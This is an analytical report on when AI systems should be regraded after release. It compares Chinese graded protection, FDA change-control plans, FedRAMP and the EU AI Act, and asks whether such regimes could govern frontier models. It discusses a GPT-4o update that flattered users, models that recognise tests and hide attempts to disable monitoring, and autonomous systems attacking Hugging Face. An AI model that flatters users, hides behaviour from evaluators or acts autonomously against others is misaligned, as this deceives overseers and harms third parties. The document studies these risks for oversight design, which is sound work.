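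A post-release change is any change in what a model can do, or in who can make it do those things, after its developer releases it. The definition includes access because access affects the danger. If a model can find flaws in software but each search costs $5,000, mostly well-funded groups will use it. If the price falls to $5, a teenager could use it too, even though the model is the same.

Regrading means deciding a system's protection grade again because the system or its use has changed. A hospital should regrade its patient records system if the number of patients in it grows from 50,000 to 500,000, even if every model connected to the system stays the same.

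Better prompting is a hard case because it can reveal a new ability without changing the model. If a capability is anything a competent person could get a model to do, the model already had that ability at release, and a grade that ignored it was too low from the start. But nobody can try every prompt before release, so a regulator will learn of the ability only when somebody demonstrates it. It is more practical to treat the demonstration as a change than to accuse the operator of under-grading.

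The hospital's health chatbot calls a commercial model over the internet, so two operators, the model's developer and the hospital, might need to know when the chatbot changes.

| Kind of change | Who causes it | Would the developer know? | Would the hospital know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | The developer | Yes | Only if the developer announces it |
| Added tools or surrounding software | The developer, the hospital or a user | Only if it adds them itself or studies its logs | Yes, unless a user adds them |
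| Better prompting of the same weights | Anyone | Sometimes, from logs or published work | Rarely |
| Fine-tuning (further training) by others | A customer, or anyone who downloads the weights | Yes on its own service, no for downloads | Only if it does the training |
| Falling cost of use | The developer, its rivals or chipmakers | Yes | Yes, from its bill |
| A new setting | The hospital or its staff | Rarely | Yes, if staff tell the IT department |

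People can know about a change without seeing that it matters for safety. A hospital's finance office would welcome a lower bill for a model without asking who else could now afford it. Use in a new setting is also easy to miss, because nothing in the software needs to change. If nurses start using a translation tool for consent forms, its mistakes can affect whether patients understand an operation, even though the tool is as accurate as before.

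In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said its tests before release had looked good but none had measured flattery, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A business whose staff used ChatGPT could not have refused the update. Businesses that build their own products on a model can often use a dated version that stays fixed, but only until the developer retires it.

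### How much the same model can gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put improvements of different kinds on one scale. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If $P(C)$ is the performance of a plain model trained with compute $C$, and $P^{*}(C)$ is its performance with an enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain is the number $k$ for which

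$$P^{*}(C) = P(kC)$$

Most of the enhancements studied, such as tools, better prompts and software that picks the best of several answers, improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. Some matched an increase of more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The estimates come from models that are now old, and each applies only to tasks that suited the enhancement, so multiplying them together would not give a valid total.

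More recent measurements use test scores directly. In November 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that anyone can download. Moonshot reported that the model scored 23.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, without tools, and 44.9% with tools such as web search and code execution. Web search may have turned up some published answers. Moonshot had also trained the model to use tools, and a model without that training would probably have gained less from them.

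An outsider can achieve gains of this size by writing software around somebody else's model. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, at about $0.81 per puzzle. The startup Poetiq left the model's weights unchanged and wrote software that made it propose, check and revise its solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 54% for this system, at about $31 per puzzle.

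The software company LangChain reported a similar gain in February 2026. Its engineers changed only the program that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, not the model itself. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. They improved the program by studying its failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

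Letting a model work for longer also improves its results. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested models on simulated networks. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, improved its results by up to 59%. This required no special skill from the person running the model. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget.

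That relationship gives a way to estimate the effect of a price cut. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, and the ARC Prize Foundation retested the model and found no difference in performance. Anyone with a fixed budget could now buy five times as many tokens. If o3 had followed the steepest curve the institute found, the gain would have been

$$59\% \times \log_{10} 5 \approx 41\%$$

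Nobody changed o3 or the way people used it. A system of regrading that looked only for new versions would have missed the improvement.

The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues took a downloadable coding model from Alibaba and gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one high-end chip, which would cost about $24 at $3 an hour. Repeated attempts, revised prompts and further training on the model's own successes raised its score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. The exercises were fairly easy, of the kind people use to learn hacking, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can be improved cheaply than that the improved model would be a dangerous attacker.

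Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its own threshold for high risk. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but a cautious regulator would want the same experiment. The experiment could not rule out that someone with more time or better data would make the model more capable.

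Removing dangerous material from a model's training data can limit what later fine-tuning adds. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted as many as 10,000 further training steps on such material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A developer could therefore correctly judge that outsiders would struggle to retrain its model and still misjudge what the model could do once connected to the web.

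Developers can also make large gains by training an existing model further. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and in May it released what it called a minor upgrade, built on the same base model. Accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 70% to 87.5%, and the new version used nearly twice as many tokens per question. Users of DeepSeek's own app received it under the old name.

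A better new model needs its own first grade, but its release is no reason to regrade an older one. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the best model in the UK institute's tests in August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. A model released in February 2026 completed an average of 9.8. The comparison shows how quickly a fixed test becomes outdated. If a regulator had decided in 2024 that five steps marked an exceptional model, the best new models would have passed that mark within 18 months.

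### What graded protection requires after a change

Under the last clause of the grading standard, *GB/T 22240-2020* (2020), an operator must regrade a system when a change in the information it handles or the scope of its service may alter who would be harmed by damage to the system, or how badly. The operator must then decide again where the graded object ends and which level it belongs at, but the clause sets no deadline for doing so.

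This trigger works well for ordinary growth. A clinic has to regrade its database when it expands from one district to a whole province, and a hospital has to regrade its public chatbot when it connects the chatbot to patient records. The word "may" also helps, because the operator has to act on a possible change in the harm without waiting for proof.

The clause does not apply to most of the changes in the table above. If the model behind the hospital's chatbot becomes much better at writing attack code, but the hospital keeps the same patients, data and opening hours, a breakdown would harm the same people as before. A developer grading its own secret weights has a stronger reason to reconsider the grade, because a thief would gain more from a more capable model. But it would still have to argue that an increase in the weights' value counts as a change in the information the system handles.

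The operator also decides whether the trigger applies. A hospital that correctly chose Level 2 five years ago can end up with too low a grade without making any false statement if it never reconsiders. The 2007 administrative measures partly address this. When police inspect systems at Level 3 or 4, they must check whether the system's security needs have changed and whether the original grade is still accurate. An operator that changes its grade must file again. But the measures require no such routine inspection at Level 2, where a grade that has become too low would matter most.

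Periodic tests do little to show whether a grade should be reopened, because testers take the existing grade as given. Sabio's *What is China's MLPS Filing and Who Needs one?* lists a yearly internal review for systems at every level. That review would be a sensible time to check whether the grade still fits, but the regulation Sabio cites for it appears to be the unadopted 2018 draft.

The 2025 refiling, which Yin and colleagues call "comprehensive and dynamic", also covered Level 2 systems, but it followed the ministry's timetable regardless of when systems changed. If an operator updated its filing in April 2025 and connected a chatbot to its records in May, the filing would not cover the chatbot unless the operator reported the change separately. Operators at Level 3 and above would have another chance to report it in their next yearly protection plan.

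An expiry date on filing certificates has the same limitation. It can make an operator that has forgotten about a system return to the police, but it cannot show that the grade was right on any day before the certificate expires, since the system may change in the first week.

Going through the procedure again takes time. Sabio, writing for AppInChina, which sells help with filings, estimates that getting from classification to certificate takes four to six months for a Level 3 system and two to four months for a Level 2 system, or six weeks at Level 2 if the paperwork is right the first time. These estimates are plausible, but they are for first filings, and a regrading that leaves the controls mostly unchanged should be quicker.

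Two newer Chinese rules address change more directly. In June 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two ministries issued measures on data security risk assessment, which took effect on 20 August. As 法治网 reports, organisations that handle "important data", a legal category for data whose loss could harm the country or the public, must carry out an assessment every year. If a significant change in the data's security could make the data less safe, they must also promptly assess the changed part and whatever it affects, but they do not have to repeat the whole assessment. Handlers of ordinary data are only encouraged to carry out an assessment every three years.

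An organisation can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body, which may not subcontract the work. Authorities at provincial level and above can check the reports. Reassessing only what a change affects is a useful approach for AI, provided the organisation can tell what that is. If the hospital replaces one storage server, its engineers can trace the connections, but a company that retrains a model to be better at medicine may also change how it answers questions about chemistry.

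The other rule covers public AI services. According to a Guangzhou government guide, providers must file changes and cancellations as well as the original service. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider has ten working days to report a change in its filed information, which includes the service's form, field of use, type of algorithm and self-assessment. New weights may change only the self-assessment, so a provider could reasonably disagree with the authorities about whether to report them.

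Only one filing changed in September and October 2026, far fewer than the likely number of updates. If one in ten filed services had replaced its weights in those two months, there would have been about 125 new versions. Most updates therefore either fall outside the rule or go unreported.

### Medical devices, cloud services and the EU's AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to deal with software that changes after approval well before chatbots became common. Manufacturers of most moderate-risk medical devices must make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change in the device's intended use. Applied strictly, this rule would require a new submission nearly every time a manufacturer retrained a diagnostic model.

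Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. The agency's final guidance for AI, published in December 2024, calls this a predetermined change control plan and gives it three parts: a description of the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make; a protocol for gathering data, retraining the model, and testing and releasing the new version; and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, including how the protocol will control the risks. Under an approved plan, the manufacturer can release an update without another submission only if the update stays within the plan and passes its tests.

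Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new makes of scanner if the new version still detects at least 95% of bleeds in a test set not used in training. A version that detects 93% would not be released. A version that also looks for tumours would need a new submission however well it performed, because the plan covers only bleeding. The company therefore has to know in advance what kind of change it wants to make.

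FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, concentrates on notice. It defines a significant change as one likely to affect a system's security or privacy substantively. Its notification standard of 2025 sorts changes by how much they are likely to matter:

- Routine recurring changes, such as regular security updates, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes do not recur routinely but are unlikely to alter earlier judgements about risk. The provider must notify its customers and FedRAMP within ten business days after finishing one.
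- Transformative changes create substantial new risks that are likely to alter those judgements. The provider must give initial notice at least 30 business days before starting, final plans at least ten business days before, and further notice afterwards.

If a change would move the service to a different impact level, FedRAMP's equivalent of a protection grade, the provider needs a new assessment. Because providers classify their own changes, this arrangement has some of the same weaknesses as letting operators grade their own systems. But it gives agencies time to object to or prepare for the largest changes, which they would not have if they learned of those changes at the next yearly assessment.

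Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job or emergency care, needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Another company that makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties. As with the FDA's plans, changes that the provider described in advance do not count, even if the system makes them itself as it continues to learn.

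These duties are not yet in force, and recent amendments have changed their dates. According to the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* web page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates, so until then the Act will not produce a record of failures that could prompt a provider to revisit an old assessment.

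General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative test for when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. The test is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses one third of a legal threshold instead. The threshold is $10^{25}$ operations for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

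The fine-tuning described by Wei and colleagues would fall far short. A high-end chip of the type they assumed can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so eight hours amounts to at most

$$8 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 3 \times 10^{19}$$

Even the lower of the two substitute figures, $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, is about a thousand times higher. The guideline is meant to spare small firms from heavy duties when they adapt a model to their needs, and it does that well. But it is a poor way to detect new abilities, because a small amount of further training can uncover an ability that the original developer's training had already produced.

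Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models accept a stricter rule. They must update their safety report when a change materially undermines their reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. If companies make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. They must also normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

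### One update under four rules

A hypothetical company sells emergency departments an assistant that reads a patient's symptoms and advises the nurse how soon the patient should see a doctor. The company runs it for hospitals in China, for American hospitals, including one that belongs to the federal government, and for hospitals in the EU once the high-risk rules apply there.

The company plans an update in two steps. First it will retrain the model on 200,000 more past cases, which should make the advice more accurate. Then it will let the assistant order blood tests without asking the nurse.

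| Rule | Trigger | After the retraining | After it can order tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded protection | A change in information or service scope may alter who would be harmed, or how badly | No regrading | The operator must reconsider the grade, which probably stays at Level 3 |
| FDA | A change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use | No new submission if an approved plan covers it; otherwise probably one | New submission |
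| FedRAMP | A change is likely to affect security or privacy substantively | No notice if routine; otherwise notice within ten business days afterwards | Notice 30 business days beforehand if it creates substantial new risks |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | New assessment only if the company had not planned it and it affects compliance | New assessment, because the assistant now acts instead of advising |

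The FDA and the EU would both require the company to establish that patients will still be safe before it lets the assistant order tests. FedRAMP would focus more on whether the new connection to the laboratory opens a way into patient data. Under graded protection, the grade could stay the same because damage to the assistant would already have been serious before the change, but the controls for the new connection would still have to meet Level 3.

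Results vary more for the retraining because they depend on what the company documented beforehand. With an approved plan, the company could retrain every two months and meet the FDA's requirements without seeking approval again. Under FedRAMP, retraining every two months might count as a routine change that needs no notice, while a single retraining would require notice.

Suppose the retraining has also made the model better at writing attack code, which nobody intended or checked for. The tests in the company's medical plan would not reveal this, because they measure how many urgent patients the assistant recognises. The EU's rules for high-risk systems would require accuracy and resistance to attack, but not a search for unrelated abilities. FedRAMP's trigger could apply if the company knew about the ability and saw it as a security risk. The grade in China would not change. Of the rules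 described here, only the code of practice would have the company look for the ability, and only if the company had developed one of the most capable general-purpose models.

### A year of updates and one test

A yearly test is poorly suited to a product that changes every couple of months. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. In the following example, a developer releases a new version every eight weeks, and a test of the model's behaviour takes six weeks from start to report. Testers start the day the first version is released and return exactly a year later.

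| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Version 1 goes live and the first test begins |
| 6 | The testers report on version 1 |
| 8 | Version 2 replaces version 1 |
| 16–48 | Versions 3 to 7 follow, eight weeks apart |
| 52 | The second test begins, on version 7 |
| 56 | Version 8 replaces version 7 |
| 58 | The testers report on version 7, which the developer has already replaced |

In the first year, the public uses a version with a finished test only between weeks 6 and 8, so the running version is untested for 50 of 52 weeks (96%). In the second year, the report arrives two weeks after the version it describes is no longer in use, so the running version is untested all year. The third test, in week 104, again coincides with a new release. Over the two years, the running version is untested for 102 of 104 weeks (98%).

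More frequent testing helps less than one might hope. If testers examined every version from the day of its release, the untested share would be

$$U = \min\left(1, \frac{T}{u}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the test and $u$ is the time between updates. With a six-week test and an eight-week interval, this is 75%. To bring the share down to 10%, testers would have to finish in about four working days. The developer would also need six or seven tests a year. Sabio puts the yearly fee for a Level 3 grade test at about $13,000, and six and a half tests at that price would cost $84,500.

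The developer could instead hold back each version until its test is finished. The running version would then always have passed, but every improvement, including safety repairs, would reach users six weeks late. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it returned to an earlier one, and making users wait six weeks for that would have been absurd. Such a rule therefore needs exceptions for returning to a version that has already passed and for urgent repairs, which would be tested after release.

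The 98% figure applies to tests of the model's behavior, where one update can alter any answer. It would be misleading for an ordinary grade test, because most of what that test covers, such as backups, passwords and network boundaries, stays the same when a developer replaces the weights. A hospital's yearly report on its servers may still describe them fairly well six months later.

A developer could also run a short automatic check after every update and order a full test only if the results changed. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 2% of 1,000 test questions and the new one would do so for 4% of similar questions. With another 1,000 questions, an ordinary statistical test would detect the difference about 75% of the time. The check could take an hour instead of six weeks. It would work for the dangers the questions cover, such as wrong doses, but it could not reveal a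 new ability that nobody had thought to ask about.

All these schedules assume that the developer decides when the running version changes. When weights are downloadable, hundreds of versions may be in use at once. One hospital might run the original for five years while a stranger fine-tunes a copy and shares it under a similar name. If testers examined the original file every year, they would get much the same answers and learn nothing about the copies. For these models, it makes more sense to have a capable, well-funded team try to make the model dangerous before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The grade would then reflect what others could turn the model into.

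## Whether a graded regime could govern frontier models

If a model's grade reflects what a capable team could turn it into, somebody still has to decide what the developer must do at that grade, check that the developer has done it, and stop the release if it hasn't. A regime governs frontier models to the extent that all this happens before a model is dangerous enough to need it. The argument that a graded regime could manage this has five premises:

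1. A regulator can set a model's grade before the model does harm.
2. Each grade has known controls that are sufficient for it.
3. Outsiders can reliably test whether the grade is right and the controls work.
4. A test result stays valid until the next test.
5. The authority can act on whoever runs the model.

All five premises are roughly true of a hospital's patient database, yet graded protection works imperfectly even there. Each premise is weaker for frontier models, but one that fails as stated may hold in a narrower form that a regulator could build on.

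### Setting a grade in advance

A protection grade leaves out most of what a working model could do. A regulator could instead assess how much harm the model itself could cause, but that harm depends largely on the model's abilities. The regulator would then have to measure those abilities or use something that predicts them, usually training compute.

Training compute has advantages as a basis for grading. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so it can have safeguards ready by the time the model is finished. A model also can't lower its grade by doing badly on a test. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

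On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than that, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the count includes the later stages of training. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, so the threshold may still cover them.

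Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that some models below the line had pushed the frontier forward. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he adds that relying on $10^{26}$ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in summer 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a line of $10^{25}$, the figure the EU already uses for models posing systemic risk. McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The disclosure makes Anthropic look good, but it is easier to believe because it also invites more regulation of the company.

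A lower line would help only for a while. If developers need $g$ times less compute each year to reach the same ability, a threshold that starts at $C_0$ has to fall to

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

after $t$ years to catch the same models. With $g = 3$, an illustrative figure, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years. Each cut would also bring in more companies with modest models.

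Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed another early measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength, but points out that it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

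Measuring ability directly avoids these problems but takes longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. A developer can test for that ability by having novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing their success. This requires a working model, which the developer's own staff may be using long before the public does. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased internal models, dating from August, September and November. The newest scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

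A regulator could use compute or company size to decide which developers must measure their models' abilities, and then use the results to set each model's grade. Measurement would take place at set points during training and again before release. An early draft from American federal lawmakers used company size, covering only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A revenue threshold lasts longer than a compute threshold because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability but don't change a company's revenue. However, it would miss a small laboratory with a very capable model.

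China's experience supports grading in advance only for ordinary systems, which operators grade at the design stage. It does not show whether anyone can grade an AI model's ability before it appears, because China's standard for grading AI applications is still a draft.

### Controls that are enough

A hospital at Level 3 can look up the requirements it must meet. Frontier developers have written their own equivalents, and the table shows the versions published on the dates listed.

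| Framework | Thresholds | What follows when a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | A separate set for each danger, such as cyberattack or the automation of AI research | Recommended security against theft, and a reasoned case for safety before wide release |
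| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) | Separate ones for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons or automated AI research | Stronger protection against theft and misuse, and published reports on the remaining risk |

The three companies have no common scale, so a regulator that adopted their frameworks could end up with three grades for the same model. A government could fix this by writing one scale, but deciding which controls are enough at its top grade is much harder.

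OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate controls, so nobody had specified them when OpenAI wrote the rule. China's Basic Requirements similarly leave the controls for Level 5 unspecified. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattack and released them, so it must have settled on controls or changed the rule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

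Developers also find it hard to show that their controls are sufficient. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Two months earlier, METR had found the evidence in Anthropic's report on sabotage mostly clear. These reviews suggest that an outside reviewer can tell a strong case from a weak one even where nobody can write a checklist.

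A regulator could therefore set different kinds of requirements for different dangers. A list of controls makes sense for preventing theft of a model's weights, because security engineers know a good deal about how to do this, for example by limiting who can reach the weights and how much data can leave the building. For misuse by customers, the rule could set a measured target, such as how many hours a skilled team must spend to get around the safeguards. Nobody has a comparable list of controls for a model that works against its developer, so the developer would have to make a reasoned case and wait until reviewers accepted it.

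The Chinese record supports the claim that a list of basic controls can remove the worst neglect. It undermines the stronger claim that such a list is sufficient, because a system can meet nearly every control and still leave attackers a way in.

### Outsiders as testers

A database does not behave better because a tester is watching, but a model may. Suppose a model would try to disable its monitoring in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. The chance that testers see at least one attempt in 40 test tasks is

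$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.1)^{40} \approx 18\%$$

If the model never recognised a test, the chance would be 87%. Repeating the same kind of test closes that gap slowly, because the model would recognise most of the new tests too.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders learn too little from examining only the finished model. A model may recognise that it is being tested, some of the worst failures may happen inside the company before release, and much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo says that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

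Two developers let evaluators further inside in late 2026.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its priorities only within that run |
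| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and their raw reasoning | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports the terms at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and METR, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its own agreement. OpenAI also took on Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers,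 and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

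Giving an outside assessor good access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR could freely state the overall conclusions of its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and it is also a reason to have a government body that can read the unredacted assessment.

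Chinese law is stronger on this point, because the police receive the full report of a compulsory test. The voluntary American arrangements look better on payment. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, and METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But the developers still choose the evaluators, and OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and decides on Transluce's requests for more access.

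China's experience supports compulsory access and weakens the case for trusting testers chosen by the client, but it offers no guidance on models that recognise tests. Regulators can partly work around that last problem. A model that succeeds at an attack in a test has the ability, whatever it suspected about the test, but one that fails may either lack the ability or be holding back. A careful regulator would therefore let test results raise a model's grade but would not lower a grade because of failures alone. To assess a model's behaviour rather than its abilities, evaluators can read the records of its ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. Apollo plans to do this at OpenAI.

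### How long a result lasts

In February 2026, the best model finished only part of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute then built harder networks. On 1 December, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these in every completed run, though the network had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. The institute had expected this test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

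The institute switched off the models' safeguards for its tests, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. The tests are still the right kind of evidence for grading, because someone who steals a model or a clever customer might get around the safeguards.

These results show that a grading scale can stop separating the strongest models within months, though not that a February verdict on a February model was wrong. If a regulator had defined its top grade in spring 2026 by success on the first network, by December it could not have distinguished models that could take over a weakly defended company from models that could take over a hardened one. The trend is general. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a broad index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

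New models also make other organisations' test results go out of date sooner. A hospital that passed its yearly grade test in March 2026 had adequate defences against the attackers of that spring. By December its servers hadn't changed, but attackers might have had much better tools, and its next test wasn't due until the following March. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the British cyber agency responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

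A defender of the premise could answer, largely correctly, that a test of one version with fixed tools and permissions remains good evidence about that version. This suggests attaching each result to a version and a set of permissions, and letting it lapse when either changes. Between tests, the regulator would need other information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. A sharp rise in the share of research done by AI would be a good reason to test sooner.

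Chinese experience undermines the premise even for slower-moving systems, as the need for the 2025 refiling showed.

### Reaching whoever runs the model

Graded protection works on operators with a known address, whom the police can inspect and fine. China's experience supports the idea that a graded regime could govern frontier models run by such operators, though many AI services were still ignoring the Chinese regime in 2026.

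When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can become an operator. A regulator can't inspect operators it doesn't know about or recall files that thousands of people have copied. Foreign developers pose a separate problem, because an American regulator has no right to inspect Moonshot or DeepSeek, and the Chinese police have no power over an American clinic that runs a Chinese model on its own computers. Graded protection offers no tested solution to either problem.

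Some proposals for international agreements would deal with this by monitoring the largest data centres, on the assumption that dangerous models need them. backslashN sees Anthropic's disclosure as a problem for such plans, because a capable model that needs less compute can be trained on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. The worry is reasonable, though a cluster able to perform $10^{25}$ operations in a few months is still large and expensive.

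A graded regime could only partly control models with downloadable weights. After the weights are published, authorities in the developer's country can no longer control the model by acting on one identifiable company, so the model should meet the strictest test before publication. Authorities can also place duties on the firms that host downloadable models and on businesses that build them into products. Against a determined user abroad, the regime would mostly delay access. If downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by nine months, strict rules on the closed ones would delay wide access to a dangerous ability by about nine months. That delay could be very useful if hospitals and power companies repaired their systems in the meantime, but of little use otherwise.

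### A regime that could survive

The narrower premises support a different regime from the one China runs. It would grade models and applications separately. A model's grade would reflect what a strong team could get it to do with its safeguards off. An application's grade would reflect where people use it, what it has permission to do and how many people a failure would hurt.

Each operator would have to meet the requirements for its own system's grade. An operator that could use a model without the developer's safeguards would also have to meet the requirements for the model's grade. Suppose the hospital's booking agent is a Level 3 application that calls a Level 4 model through the developer's filtered service. The hospital would have Level 3 duties, and the developer would have to protect and monitor the model at Level 4. If the hospital instead licensed a private copy of the model and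 ran it on its own servers, it would have to protect that copy at Level 4, which would probably persuade it to go back to the filtered service.

Certain events would reopen a grade without waiting for a date:

- The developer changes the weights, or somebody adds tools or permissions.
- Anyone demonstrates an ability that belongs to a higher grade, whether or not the model has changed.
- The price of a given amount of work falls by more than half.
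- The number of people who depend on an application grows tenfold.
- A serious incident occurs during training, internal use or public use.

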